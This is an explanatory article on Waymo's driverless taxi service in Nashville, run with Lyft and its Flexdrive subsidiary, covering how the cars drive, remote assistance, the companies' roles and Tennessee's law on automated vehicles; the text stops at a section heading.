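# Waymo and Lyft's driverless taxi service in Nashville

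## Robotaxis, Waymo and Lyft before the Nashville plan

In Nashville, Tennessee, anyone with a smartphone can hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, owns the cars, and its software drives them. Riders book through Waymo's app or, since September 2026, through the app of the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose subsidiary Flexdrive charges, cleans and repairs the cars.

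### Level 4 automation

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving. Many ordinary cars also steer and brake by themselves some of the time, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car controls both its steering and its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes it as "fully responsible for driving tasks within limited service areas". A Level 5 system would do all the driving on every road and in all conditions.

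A Level 4 car works only inside a limited service area, the mapped zone where riders can get in and out. The company decides what that zone includes. When a Nashville Scene editor tried the service in April 2026, the zone did not include highways.

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, applies the term to Levels 3 to 5. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. NHTSA avoids the phrase "self-driving" because it describes what a vehicle is doing at a given moment, not necessarily what it can do. Waymo prefers "fully autonomous", which means that the car runs with no human driver inside, whether or not the public can ride.

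### How the car drives

The Nashville cars are electric Jaguar I-PACEs. Before they operate in a new area, Waymo maps its lane markers, kerbs, stop signs and crosswalks. The map gives the automated driving system (ADS) the expected road layout. Because satellite signals can drop out, the ADS also compares sensor data with the map to work out exactly where the car is on the road.

Three kinds of sensor supply the live picture, according to Waymo:

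- Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off something 30 metres away. Millions of these measurements make a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, by day or night.
- Cameras, 29 of them on each I-PACE, pick up what lidar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light.
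- Radar uses radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is moving, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow.

Waymo's sensors overlap by design. In a post on its newer, sixth-generation hardware, Waymo (2026) described lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is poor.

When a robotaxi turns left across oncoming traffic, its software gets the lanes and the position of the signal from a map. Its perception stage might identify a pickup truck coming the other way and a pedestrian near the kerb. The prediction stage then works out several paths each might take, since a pedestrian can stop, walk or turn back in ways a truck cannot. Finally, the planning stage chooses a route, with a speed and steering angle for each moment. The software repeats these steps continuously, so the plan changes if the pedestrian steps out. A second computer runs in the background to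 bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails, and the steering, brakes and power supply also have backups.

All of this comes from Waymo's own description of its design, which gives little evidence of how well the design performs in traffic. After a single ride, the Nashville Scene editor reported that the car handled a busy left turn without trouble but generally cornered stiffly.

### Remote assistance

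When the software cannot confidently interpret a scene, it can send a request to remote assistance, staff elsewhere who advise the car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described their job in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026. Waymo published a shorter version the same day as *Advice, not control* (2026).

A request goes to whichever qualified agent is free. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean or empty. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Agents answer within seconds while the ADS keeps driving, and the ADS can reject their suggestions. McNamara wrote that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent replies.

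Waymo's agents do not watch any particular car continuously, and they cannot steer one remotely. The closest they have to remote steering is a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. As of the letter, staff had used the tool only in training.

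Some problems still need a person at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to climb into a Waymo car and move it manually. While in contact with Waymo, the officer took nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage.

About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars as of February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. That ratio works as long as few cars need help at once. The Spokesman-Review reported that during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a "concentrated spike" of requests about dead traffic lights, and some blocked intersections.

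Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, is entirely in the United States. The Philippine offices have concerned members of both parties in Congress. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed them at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 when questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) also names Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House, among the concerned lawmakers.

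Some of Markey's objections are stronger than others. In a letter that Capitol Releases (2026) reproduced, the senator warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. That is hard to reconcile with McNamara's description, in which the agents have no driving controls, though a captured centre could presumably still send bad advice.

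Delay is another complaint. A signal between a car and the American centres takes a median of 150 milliseconds, compared with 250 milliseconds for the overseas ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. The extra tenth of a second for overseas centres is also a small part of a wait that lasts seconds.

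The staff's point about qualifications is stronger. Agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them on local road rules, but they have never had to pass a US driving test.

The most telling item in the Markey report is the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo defends remote assistance on the grounds that the ADS will reject unsafe advice, but in this case it did not. One incident is not enough to establish an error rate, and Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars request help, calling the figure a trade secret. The other six companies Markey asked also withheld their figures. Waymo cites a 2025 audit by the certification firm TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's practices follow industry guidance on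 remote assistance. McNamara's summary of the audit covers training, procedures and cybersecurity, but not how often the advice is wrong.

On 31 March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe a separate transport bill that a House committee advanced in May by 62 votes to 2. It would require remote drivers and dispatchers of driverless commercial vehicles to work in the United States. However, its rules are for vehicles such as trucks and buses, and a different committee handles passenger car safety.

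### The steps into a new city

Waymo opens each city in roughly the same order. It first maps the city (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*), with people driving the cars while they collect the data (eWeek, *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas*). Next, the automated driving system drives with a trained safety driver at the wheel who can take over. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares the cars' driving in the new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, and adjusts the software where needed. It then tests the changes in simulation and on the road. Waymo gave no figure there for how well the cars must drive before the safety driver gets out, so an outsider cannot check the decision against a published standard.

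After Waymo removes the safety drivers in a city, its first passengers are its employees. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*, describes this stage in Miami, where the company removed its safety drivers in November 2025 and planned to open the service to the public the following year. Waymo (2026) announced the same arrangement for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. A headline such as NTD's *Waymo Goes Fully Autonomous in Nashville* (2026) can therefore mislead, because when it appeared in February 2026, nobody outside the company could book a ride.

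Waymo then invites members of the public to ride. In April, it began inviting people in Nashville who had downloaded the app "on a rolling basis" (Waymo, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* describes the same gradual admission in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city. Finally, Waymo drops the invitations, as it did in Nashville in June (Waymo, 2026).

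Waymo now moves from testing to public service much faster than it once did. In Phoenix, its first city, the first early riders came in 2017 and driverless rides opened to the public in 2020 (Waymo, 2022). In Nashville, testing began in March 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026* (2025), and open access followed about fifteen months later.

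### Matching riders with cars

In ride-hailing, dispatch is the decision about which car serves which request. Sending the nearest free car to one rider can leave another with a much longer wait. Suppose car A is two minutes from a rider downtown and three minutes from a rider in East Nashville, while car B is four minutes from the first rider and twelve from the second. If the downtown rider gets car A, the waits are two and twelve minutes. If the downtown rider gets car B instead, they are four and three. A dispatch system therefore has to consider the requests and the free cars together. Lyft's Jeremy Bird explained in Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* that the factors for the Nashville fleet include location, distance and how many cars are available.

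Good dispatch raises utilisation, the share of a car's available time that it spends serving riders. A car that serves riders for 12 of its 20 available hours has a utilisation of 60 per cent. A robotaxi carries expensive sensors and computers, and it earns nothing while it waits. Bird said Lyft would hold itself most accountable for achieving high utilisation, whichever app riders used.

Keeping cars available also requires fleet management: charging, cleaning, inspecting, repairing and storing them, usually in a building called a depot. In ordinary ride-hailing, the driver handles most of this, including noticing spilled coffee or a worn tyre and stopping to refuel. Without a driver, someone else has to do all of it for every car. In Nashville, Lyft manages the fleet, while Waymo remains responsible for the software and sensors, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the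 Lyft app in Nashville*.

### The companies

Waymo began in 2009 as a secret project inside Google. By September 2025 it was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Riders in Austin and Atlanta used the app of Uber, Lyft's larger rival. Waymo's *Bringing fully autonomous rides to Nashville, in partnership with Lyft* (2025) reported hundreds of thousands of rides a week, and by then the company's software had driven more than 100 million miles on public roads. A year later, Lyft was advertising that Waymo provided 500,000 trips a week.

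Lyft started in 2012. Its main business is connecting riders with human drivers, but it also offers taxis, bikes and scooters, and says it operates in nearly 1,000 cities. It had no robotaxi technology comparable to Waymo's. The Independent reports that the two companies ran a small trial together in Phoenix in 2019.

Lyft bought Flexdrive in 2020 to help supply rental cars to its drivers. By the time of the Nashville announcement, Lyft (2025) said Flexdrive had more than eight years of experience and 15,000 vehicles across dozens of North American locations. Flexdrive rented these cars to people who drove them for work every day, so its business depended on keeping high-mileage cars running, and each car had a driver who could report when something broke. Its software tracks each car, flags upcoming maintenance and manages charging.

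## The September 2025 agreement and who does what

Waymo and Lyft announced the Nashville service in separate statements on 17 September 2025. Waymo planned to start running cars without a driver "in the coming months" and to open the service to the public in 2026. Lyft said Flexdrive would provide "end-to-end fleet management", meaning vehicle maintenance, infrastructure and depot operations. Neither company gave a fleet size in its announcement, but Waymo planned to reach hundreds of cars over time, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis are coming to Nashville in 2026* (2025). Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, welcomed the cars in a statement included in Waymo's post.

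### Two stages of access

Riders would book through Waymo's app at first and later through Lyft's as well. Lyft said its app would offer the cars "later in 2026", while Waymo wrote only that the option would come "as our service grows". *Waymo says it will partner with Lyft for a robotaxi debut* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Waymo declined to give a date. The cars reached Lyft's app in September 2026.

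Until then, Lyft would only manage the fleet, including cleaning and charging the cars, and riders would not need to deal with Lyft. This sequence gave Waymo several months to sign up Nashville riders directly before its cars appeared on Lyft's app.

Riders would use Waymo's app to request a Waymo, while Lyft's app could match them with either a robotaxi or a car with a human driver. Lyft described "matched rides", in which a customer asks for a ride and Lyft's system finds a vehicle, and it planned to run Waymo's cars "alongside Lyft's broader driver community".

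### One fleet for two apps

Lyft called the link between the apps a "dynamic marketplace integration", meaning that both apps draw on one pool of cars and neither has a fleet of its own. In its prepared remarks on third-quarter results, Lyft (2025) used the plainer term "shared fleet".

Suppose Nashville has 100 free cars, with 60 reserved for Waymo's app and 40 for Lyft's. A concert ends, and 80 people request a car through Waymo and 20 through Lyft. Under the fixed split, 20 of Waymo's customers wait while 20 of Lyft's cars sit idle. With a shared pool, all 100 people get a car. Lyft meant this when it said the approach "maximizes fleet utilization".

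The benefit depends on the two apps being busy at different times. If each app receives 80 requests at once, all 100 cars are in use and 60 people wait, with or without a shared pool. The companies then need a rule for whose customers come first, and they did not publish one. Lyft said the integration "enables Waymo to make its vehicles available" for Lyft rides, which suggests that Waymo controls how many of its cars Lyft's customers can use. The dispatch factors that Lyft's Jeremy Bird listed a year later do not settle whose customers come first either.

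### Who does each job

The announcements describe the division of work only in broad terms. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Waymo owns the vehicles and keeps the regulatory approvals. Neither company's announcement lists cleaning among the Nashville duties, but Waymo told Mathews at the time of the announcements that Lyft would do it.

| Task | Who does it | In the September 2025 announcements? |
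|---|---|---|
| Owning the cars | Waymo | Implied |
| Automated driving system | Waymo | Yes |
| Remote assistance | Waymo | No |
| Regulatory approvals | Waymo | No |
| Charging | Flexdrive | Yes, as part of the depot plan |
| Cleaning | Flexdrive | No |
| Maintenance and repair | Flexdrive | Yes |
| Building the depot | Lyft | Yes |
| Running the depot | Flexdrive | Yes |
| Help at the roadside | Unclear | No |
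| Customer app | Waymo at first, then Waymo and Lyft | Yes |
| Dispatch | Both apps, from one pool of cars | In outline |

It is least clear who provides roadside help. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, listed it among Flexdrive's duties when the companies announced the deal, but neither company mentions it in its own text. Waymo's Event Response Team works remotely, so somebody else has to go to the car. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, may also be involved. It advertised in Nashville for an *Autonomous Vehicle Roadside Assistance Agent* to troubleshoot self-driving cars, deal with the public and report back to engineers. If those cars are Waymo's, a contractor does at least some of the roadside work.

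The companies' roles also overlap in the depot, where Flexdrive's technicians handle cars fitted with Waymo's equipment. In *Flexdrive by Lyft's Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*, Flexdrive's chief executive, Parks (2026), wrote that both companies administer the training for this work.

Passengers who book through Lyft must first agree to Waymo's terms of service, according to Lyft. During the ride, they can get help through either Lyft's app or the Waymo screen in the car.

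### Flexdrive's record and the promised depot

According to Parks, Flexdrive opened its first site in Atlanta in 2016 and had grown to 24 sites and roughly 15,000 vehicles by April 2026. Lyft based its case for Flexdrive on a record of "over eight years managing 15,000 vehicles", which could suggest that the fleet was that size throughout. About three of those eight years came before Lyft bought the company in 2020. Transport Topics reported that one of Flexdrive's existing locations was in Nashville.

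Even 300 Waymo cars would add only 2 per cent to Flexdrive's fleet, so their number was not much of a challenge. Handling driverless cars was a bigger change, because the company had built its business on vehicles that people drove.

Parks played this down, saying "Nashville isn't where we're learning how to do this." But in an advert for a *Fleet Operations Associate (Day Shift)*, Flexdrive asked applicants to help "pioneer this new chapter" at its "first AV [autonomous vehicle] depot". The advert seems closer to the truth. In its third-quarter remarks, Lyft named three driverless services that Flexdrive would support, in Nashville, Dallas and Europe, and none had started yet. Flexdrive's record was good evidence that it could keep heavily used cars on the road, but weaker evidence that it could do the same for driverless ones.

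Lyft also promised to build a depot for the fleet, with charging and repair facilities. The announcement gave no address, size, cost or opening date, and neither company said who would pay for the building. Later details put its size at 80,000 square feet and its planned opening in autumn 2026, months after the first public rides.

### What the companies did not disclose

Waymo would not say what rides would cost or whether fares would differ between the two apps. Nicole Gavel, Waymo's head of business development and strategic partnerships, told Bloomberg that more details would follow in 2026. When the cars joined Lyft's app, The Next Web reported that riders would pay nothing extra if matched with one. That compares the price of a robotaxi with that of a human-driven car on Lyft, not the price of the same trip on Lyft and Waymo.

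The companies also did not disclose how they would pay each other, which affects what the deal rewards Lyft for. A fixed fee for each car would bring Lyft more money as the fleet grew, even if many of the cars sat idle, while a share of each fare would pay Lyft only when the cars carried passengers. In November 2025 Lyft described the partnership to investors as a "win-win" without giving a revenue figure.

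A Lyft spokesperson told Mathews that the deal was a "multi-year partnership" but did not say how many years it would last. The spokesperson added that both companies "have ambitions" to work together in more cities. Gavel likewise said Waymo was open to further launches with Lyft, but neither company announced a second city.

### The market's reaction

Lyft's shares were up 9.3 per cent on the news shortly after trading began, while Uber's were down 3.4 per cent, Molla reported in *Lyft jumps as it gets partnership with Google's Waymo for Nashville expansion*. Bloomberg, in a story Transport Topics also carried, reported that Lyft gained as much as 16 per cent after the market opened, and Axios put the rise at more than 10 per cent. The figures differ at least partly because share prices move during the day.

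Lyft operated in nearly 1,000 cities, so one city could not add much to its revenue, and nobody outside the two companies knew the financial terms. The rise in Lyft's shares therefore probably reflected what the deal implied about its future. Until then, Uber had been Waymo's main ride-hailing partner, and investors had reason to worry that robotaxis would leave Lyft behind. Lyft's shares also started from a low base and were still about 50 per cent below their level at the end of 2019, according to The Independent's *Waymo's robotaxi expansion will get a Lyft in Nashville next year*.

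### The 2019 trial in Phoenix

Two news reports made claims about the partnership that are incorrect as worded and that the companies did not make in their 2025 announcements. Bloomberg wrote that Lyft was working with Waymo "for the first time". A year later, *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* (Tamburin and Muller, 2026) called Nashville the first city where people could get a Waymo through Lyft's app.

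Waymo and Lyft had worked together on pilot projects as early as 2017, according to Mathews. In May 2019, Waymo's *Partnering with Lyft to serve more riders in Metro Phoenix* set out a plan to put 10 vehicles on Lyft's app over the following months, so that Lyft customers in the area could choose a Waymo for eligible trips. Smart Cities Dive reported that the cars had previously been open only to subscribers of Waymo's own service, Waymo One.

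The vehicles were Chrysler Pacifica minivans, according to The Drive's *Autonomous Waymo Vans Now Available On The Lyft App In Phoenix, Arizona* (2019). Another developer, Aptiv, had already been offering self-driving rides to Lyft customers in Las Vegas for more than a year. The Independent reports that the Phoenix arrangement ended after Waymo finished its tests there and opened driverless rides to everyone on its own app.

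Mathews, who mentions the Phoenix trial, more carefully described the Nashville deal as Waymo's "first major commercial partnership" with Lyft. If "commercial" means that passengers pay, the word doesn't clearly exclude the Phoenix trial, because Waymo did not say in its post announcing that trial what Lyft customers would pay. Waymo was already calling Waymo One "commercial" in the same post, and Boudway (2019), in *Waymo, Alphabet's Self-Driving Taxi Service, Takes the Slow Lane to Customer Acquisition*, described Waymo as the only self-driving company then carrying paying customers on public roads.

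The description works better if "commercial" means a lasting business rather than a small trial. The Phoenix plan involved 10 vans, compared with the hundreds of cars planned for Nashville, and one of its stated purposes was to collect feedback. The vans also seem to have had safety drivers. The direct evidence is weak because it comes from a news text that someone reposted on an investors' forum as *Waymo partner with Lyft* (2019). But it is consistent with Waymo not opening driverless rides to the Phoenix public until 2020.

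The Next Web made a broader claim in September 2026, that Nashville was the first market where one driverless fleet served two competing apps. Phoenix also counts against that claim, because riders there could get a Waymo through Uber from 2023, when Waymo's own app was already open to the public. Nashville appears to be the first place where Lyft's customers could get a Waymo with nobody at the wheel from a fleet that Lyft itself looked after.

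## The Tennessee law that let the cars onto Nashville's streets

Waymo and Lyft did not need Nashville's permission for their plan because Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act lets a car drive on public streets with no human driver inside and bars cities from regulating such cars. The legislature had passed the Act, Senate Bill 151, eight years earlier, and it took effect on 6 June 2017. It is now chapter 30 of title 55 of the state's code, which Justia's *Automated Vehicles Act* (2025) lists as eight sections.

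### The conditions for running without a driver

The Act as signed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 474*, covers technology that can do all the driving "without any supervision by a human operator". That means Levels 4 and 5. Such a car may now run without a driver if it meets three conditions:

- The car can obey Tennessee's traffic and equipment laws, and its manufacturer certified when building it that it met federal safety standards. A federal or state exemption can excuse a car from this condition.
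- The car can reach a "minimal risk condition" if its automated driving system (ADS) fails.
- The owner has registered the car, and any Tennessee registration identifies it as ADS-operated.

A minimal risk condition is a low-risk mode in which the car reaches "a reasonably safe state" after a failure that leaves the ADS unable to do all the driving. Waymo's backup computer is there to bring the car to such a state. The Act does not define "reasonably safe". Pulling onto the shoulder would surely qualify, but stopping in a traffic lane is more debatable, because another driver might hit the car.

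The Act requires no permit, road test or safety report before the first driverless trip. Texas also has a statewide rule, but it is stricter. Commercial operators there need an authorisation and must file a plan for how first responders should deal with their cars, according to TxDMV, the state's motor vehicle department. Tennessee instead relies on punishment, making it a Class A misdemeanour to knowingly run a driverless car that does not meet the Act's conditions.

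### What the federal government regulates

Traditionally, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and local governments regulate the use of roads (Axios, *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, 2026). Congress had not passed a self-driving law by July 2026.

NHTSA's current standards cover the vehicle. Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so they fit rules written for human drivers, but certification under those rules doesn't show that the software drives well. The Trump administration is working on performance standards for automated vehicles as a longer-term project.

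NHTSA can also investigate defects and oversee recalls once a problem appears. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, Waymo recalled 672 cars in 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 because they had trouble detecting barriers such as chains and gates. The agency closed its investigation after these recalls. The later recall over flooded roads was part of the same federal system.

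Software that drives a car doesn't fit neatly into either the federal or the state role. Tennessee's Act makes an automated driving system (ADS) the legal "driver" when it is engaged, but does not require it to have a driving licence. Neither the state nor the federal government requires the Waymo Driver to pass a driving test, as new human drivers in Tennessee must.

### Insurance

The Act originally had a fourth condition, which was liability insurance of at least $5 million per incident. The Act set this condition to expire on 1 July 2021 and required two state commissioners to report by February 2020 on whether the amount should change.

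The legislature let the $5 million requirement lapse. The Tennessee Code's *Operation of ADS-operated vehicle without human driver*, which includes changes through 2024, now contains only three conditions. Counsel Stack's page on the section (2026) lists no amendment since 2017. Some online copies are misleading. FindLaw (2024), for example, still prints the requirement above the line that deletes it.

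It is less clear what insurance a driverless car needs now. The Act's final section applies the state's ordinary insurance rules to cars at "any other level" of automation, which could suggest that Level 4 cars need no insurance. The July 2026 table in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) likewise lists a Tennessee insurance rule only for Level 3.

That reading is hard to support, because the 2017 Act also added the ADS to the definition of "operator" in the state's financial responsibility law. The addition would make little sense if driverless cars were outside that law. A Waymo probably needs the same insurance as any other Tennessee car, which is how Michael McCready, an injury lawyer, described the rule to NewsChannel 5. From July 2027, owners will also have to show proof of insurance when they first register a vehicle, according to CTAS's *2026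 Index of Acts* (2026), a University of Tennessee guide for county governments.

Arizona, Georgia and Texas, where Waymo operates, also require only ordinary insurance, according to the institute's table, while California and Nevada require $5 million. These are minimums, and Waymo may carry more.

### Who is liable after a crash

Section 55-30-106 leaves liability to existing law, including product liability and common law. Under the same section, the automated driving system counts as the driver when it is fully engaged, "operated reasonably" and used according to the manufacturer's instructions.

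Software can't pay damages, so an injured person still needs a company or a human to sue. Suppose an empty Waymo runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The cyclist could argue that the automated driving system was a defective product, or that it drove negligently and its owner is liable. Both claims would be against Waymo, which makes the system and owns the car.

If a Flexdrive technician missed a worn brake, the cyclist might also have a claim against Flexdrive. If the technician ignored Waymo's instructions, the ADS might no longer count as the driver, and the Act does not specify who would be the driver instead.

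McCready called liability "clear" and placed it with the company that operates the car. That is a fair summary when the Waymo caused the crash, but the injured person still has to prove that it did. Unlike Texas law, Tennessee's Act does not require a device that records information for retrieval after a collision.

The Act also assigns a driver's usual duties at the scene of a crash. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, must promptly contact the police, and the car must stay where the law requires. The owner also completes the written reports. Passengers are not responsible for the driving, but an adult travelling with a child is responsible for the child's car seat or seat belt.

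### What Nashville can and cannot regulate

Preemption occurs when a state law takes away a city's power to regulate something. Under section 55-30-105, reproduced in Justia's *Prohibited regulation by political subdivision* (2017), no city may "by ordinance, resolution, or any other means prohibit or regulate" the use of a driverless car that complies with the Act.

To have this protection, however, the car must also obey "all laws of the political subdivision". Nashville's general traffic rules therefore apply to a Waymo as they do to everyone else. The city loses the power to single out driverless cars. On a plain reading, the line falls roughly here:

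| Possible city rule | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Ban driverless cars from the city or from one street | No |
| Require a person in every driverless car | No |
| Limit the number of robotaxis | No |
| Tax only robotaxis for each mile they drive | Probably not |
| Ban right turns on red for all vehicles | Yes |
| Close a street for a marathon | Yes |
| Ban all passenger pick-ups on a crowded block | Probably |

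Other cities have considered rules that Nashville cannot make. The Minneapolis City Council voted to require a person in each driverless car, but the mayor, Jacob Frey, announced a veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). A bill in Washington, D.C., would limit the number of robotaxis and charge their operators 15 cents a mile.

Nashville has kept using its general powers. Akers's *Metro Council delays vote on right turn at red restrictions* describes a pedestrian safety proposal that would apply to both drivers and robotaxis. The city may also be able to license driverless cars "like cabs", as Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* (2024) reported. The Act would allow this only if the licence were part of a general rule for vehicles that carry paying passengers. A special licence for robotaxis would be the kind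 of regulation that the Act forbids.

Tennessee gives local governments more power over delivery robots than over driverless cars. A 2026 law lets them regulate or ban delivery robots if they find it necessary for public safety, but Nashville cannot keep driverless cars off its streets.

### The bill that would have required a driver

In January 2025, two months before Waymo began testing in Nashville, Senator Becky Massey, a Republican from Knoxville, introduced Senate Bill 310. The bill would have banned driverless vehicles from carrying paying passengers, or carrying goods for hire between states, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB0310* (2025). Nashville Scene reported that it would have required a person with the right class of licence to sit at the wheel, monitor the system and be ready to take control.

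The bill did not become law. In February 2025 it passed "second consideration," a routine step that Senate Bill 2253, the later law on traffic tickets, passed three days after its introduction and before its committee vote. Senators then deferred Massey's bill to 2026. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0310* (2025) records its introduction but no passage, and BillTrack50 (2025) shows that the House version went no further than committee.

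### How police can ticket an empty car

The 2017 Act already made the ADS responsible for traffic violations, but it did not specify how police should deliver a ticket. Officers usually hand tickets to the driver (Police Executive Research Forum, 2025). In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They contacted the company but could not issue a ticket because, they said, "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (*Driverless Car Makes Illegal U-Turn in Front of Calif. Police Officers*, 2025).

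The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2253* (2026), as introduced by Senator Mark Pody, required police to post a notice or citation to a driverless car's registered owner whenever an officer determined that the car had committed a traffic offence. An amendment sponsored by Massey made this optional. A police agency "may establish a policy" for such offences, but any such policy must follow the procedure in the law.

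FastDemocracy's *SB 2253* (2026) records votes of 27 to 2 in the Senate and 86 to 0 in the House, both on 23 March. The governor signed the bill on 13 April, six days after the first public rides in Nashville, and it took effect immediately. Waymo supported the bill and told NewsChannel 5 that it had worked on it with Metro Nashville, the combined city and county government. The law posed little threat to the company, since it set up a predictable way to issue fines and kept the ban on local regulation.

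Suppose an empty Waymo makes an illegal left turn in front of a Nashville officer on Monday 3 August 2026, and the Metro police have adopted a policy under the law:

1. The officer determines that the ADS committed the offence. The police then have 20 business days, until 31 August, to send a citation by first-class post to Waymo, assuming that it is the registered owner. An exception allows more time if there are registration problems.
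2. The citation states the fine and, separately, any fees or court costs that could follow. If the police post it on 31 August, Waymo has until 30 September to pay.
3. If Waymo doesn't pay, the police must send a second notice and allow another 30 days before anyone can add a penalty. A second notice posted on 1 October would give Waymo until 31 October.
4. Waymo can contest the citation in court instead. If the court finds that the ADS committed the offence, it can add costs to the fine.

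When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the only penalty is a fine, which Waymo pays even if the car was on its way to a Lyft customer or leaving Flexdrive's depot. A person who keeps breaking traffic laws can lose their driving licence, but the automated driving system doesn't have one, and the 2026 law provides no equivalent penalty for a fleet.

NewsChannel 5 reported in May 2026 that Nashville police "can now issue" these citations, but it didn't mention a Metro police policy or any citation issued under the law. It is unclear whether police have used the law since.

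Austin offers some idea of what to expect. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) attributes about 77 per cent of Waymo's tickets there to a single parking habit. Austin also sends citations to the registered owner. A court official told Axios, in *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026), that identifying and summoning the right company representative was difficult and that the court had limited ways to enforce its orders. Waymo says it pays valid tickets, which would make those difficulties matter less. Tennessee's procedure also avoids a summons when the owner pays by post.

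### One state rule or local control

One argument for a statewide rule is that cars cross city boundaries. If Nashville required a person in every robotaxi and neighbouring Franklin did not, a driverless car could not take a passenger from one to the other. Without a statewide rule, a city council could also close a whole market to companies. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) reported that city leaders in Boston and Seattle had proposed banning driverless cars. Governor Bill Lee welcomed Waymo's arrival, and the company has benefited from a state law that prevented such a vote in Nashville.

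Local restrictions may also have more to do with jobs than with safety. Minnesota law doesn't mention driverless cars, which left the Minneapolis council free to act. Council member Jamal Osman warned that Waymo would "put thousands of people out of work", according to the Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*. In Nashville, Monique McClain, co-president of the roughly 400-member Tennessee Drivers' Union, told Nashville Scene that robotaxis were "a way to phase us out". A city may have good reasons to protect drivers' incomes, but those reasons don't show that it understands road safety better than the state.

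Diana Alarcon, then director of Nashville's transportation department, made a more practical case for local control in January 2024. Alarcon told a conference panel that the city could have a million people on a six-block stretch of downtown, with buses, delivery trucks, scooters and ride-hailing cars competing for kerb space. Companies had persuaded higher levels of government to take powers away from cities, Alarcon said, "yet we're the ones who are dealing with the problems".

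The city had received no notice. Alarcon learned from a newspaper that driverless cars were coming and saw them on the road the next day. Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, spent months mapping Nashville. On the day it planned to start there, California regulators suspended its licence after one of its cars had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise then withdrew its vehicles across the country, so California's decision also kept them off Nashville's streets.

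Officials elsewhere have made the same complaint. One of Philadelphia's transport advisers told a council hearing in May 2026 that the city is "entirely preempted" by Pennsylvania law. Viktoriya Wise of San Francisco's transportation agency said the city had spent years warning California about driverless cars that blocked traffic and entered fire scenes, and that state regulators took the warnings more seriously only after the Cruise crash. San Francisco's experience is good evidence that cities notice problems early, but it supports letting each city write its own rules less strongly, since the state could have acted on the same warnings.

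The arguments for a uniform rule also apply to one stricter than Tennessee's. Pennsylvania also overrides its cities, but its transport department must certify that the cars are safe before it issues a permit for passenger service. Will Carry of New York City's transportation department suggested federal certification, which would spare companies a different test in every city. Tennessee could also require companies to notify a city and plan with it before they begin, without giving the city a veto. By late 2025 Nashville's transportation department had spoken with Waymo about its testing and added a place for complaints about self-driving cars to hubNashville, the city's system for residents' reports. The Act did not require Waymo to take part in those talks.

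## From supervised testing to driverless operation, March 2025 to March 2026

Waymo tested its cars in Nashville for about eleven months with safety drivers at the wheel. On 9 February 2026, it announced that it had removed the drivers. Public rides began eight weeks later.

### Testing with safety drivers

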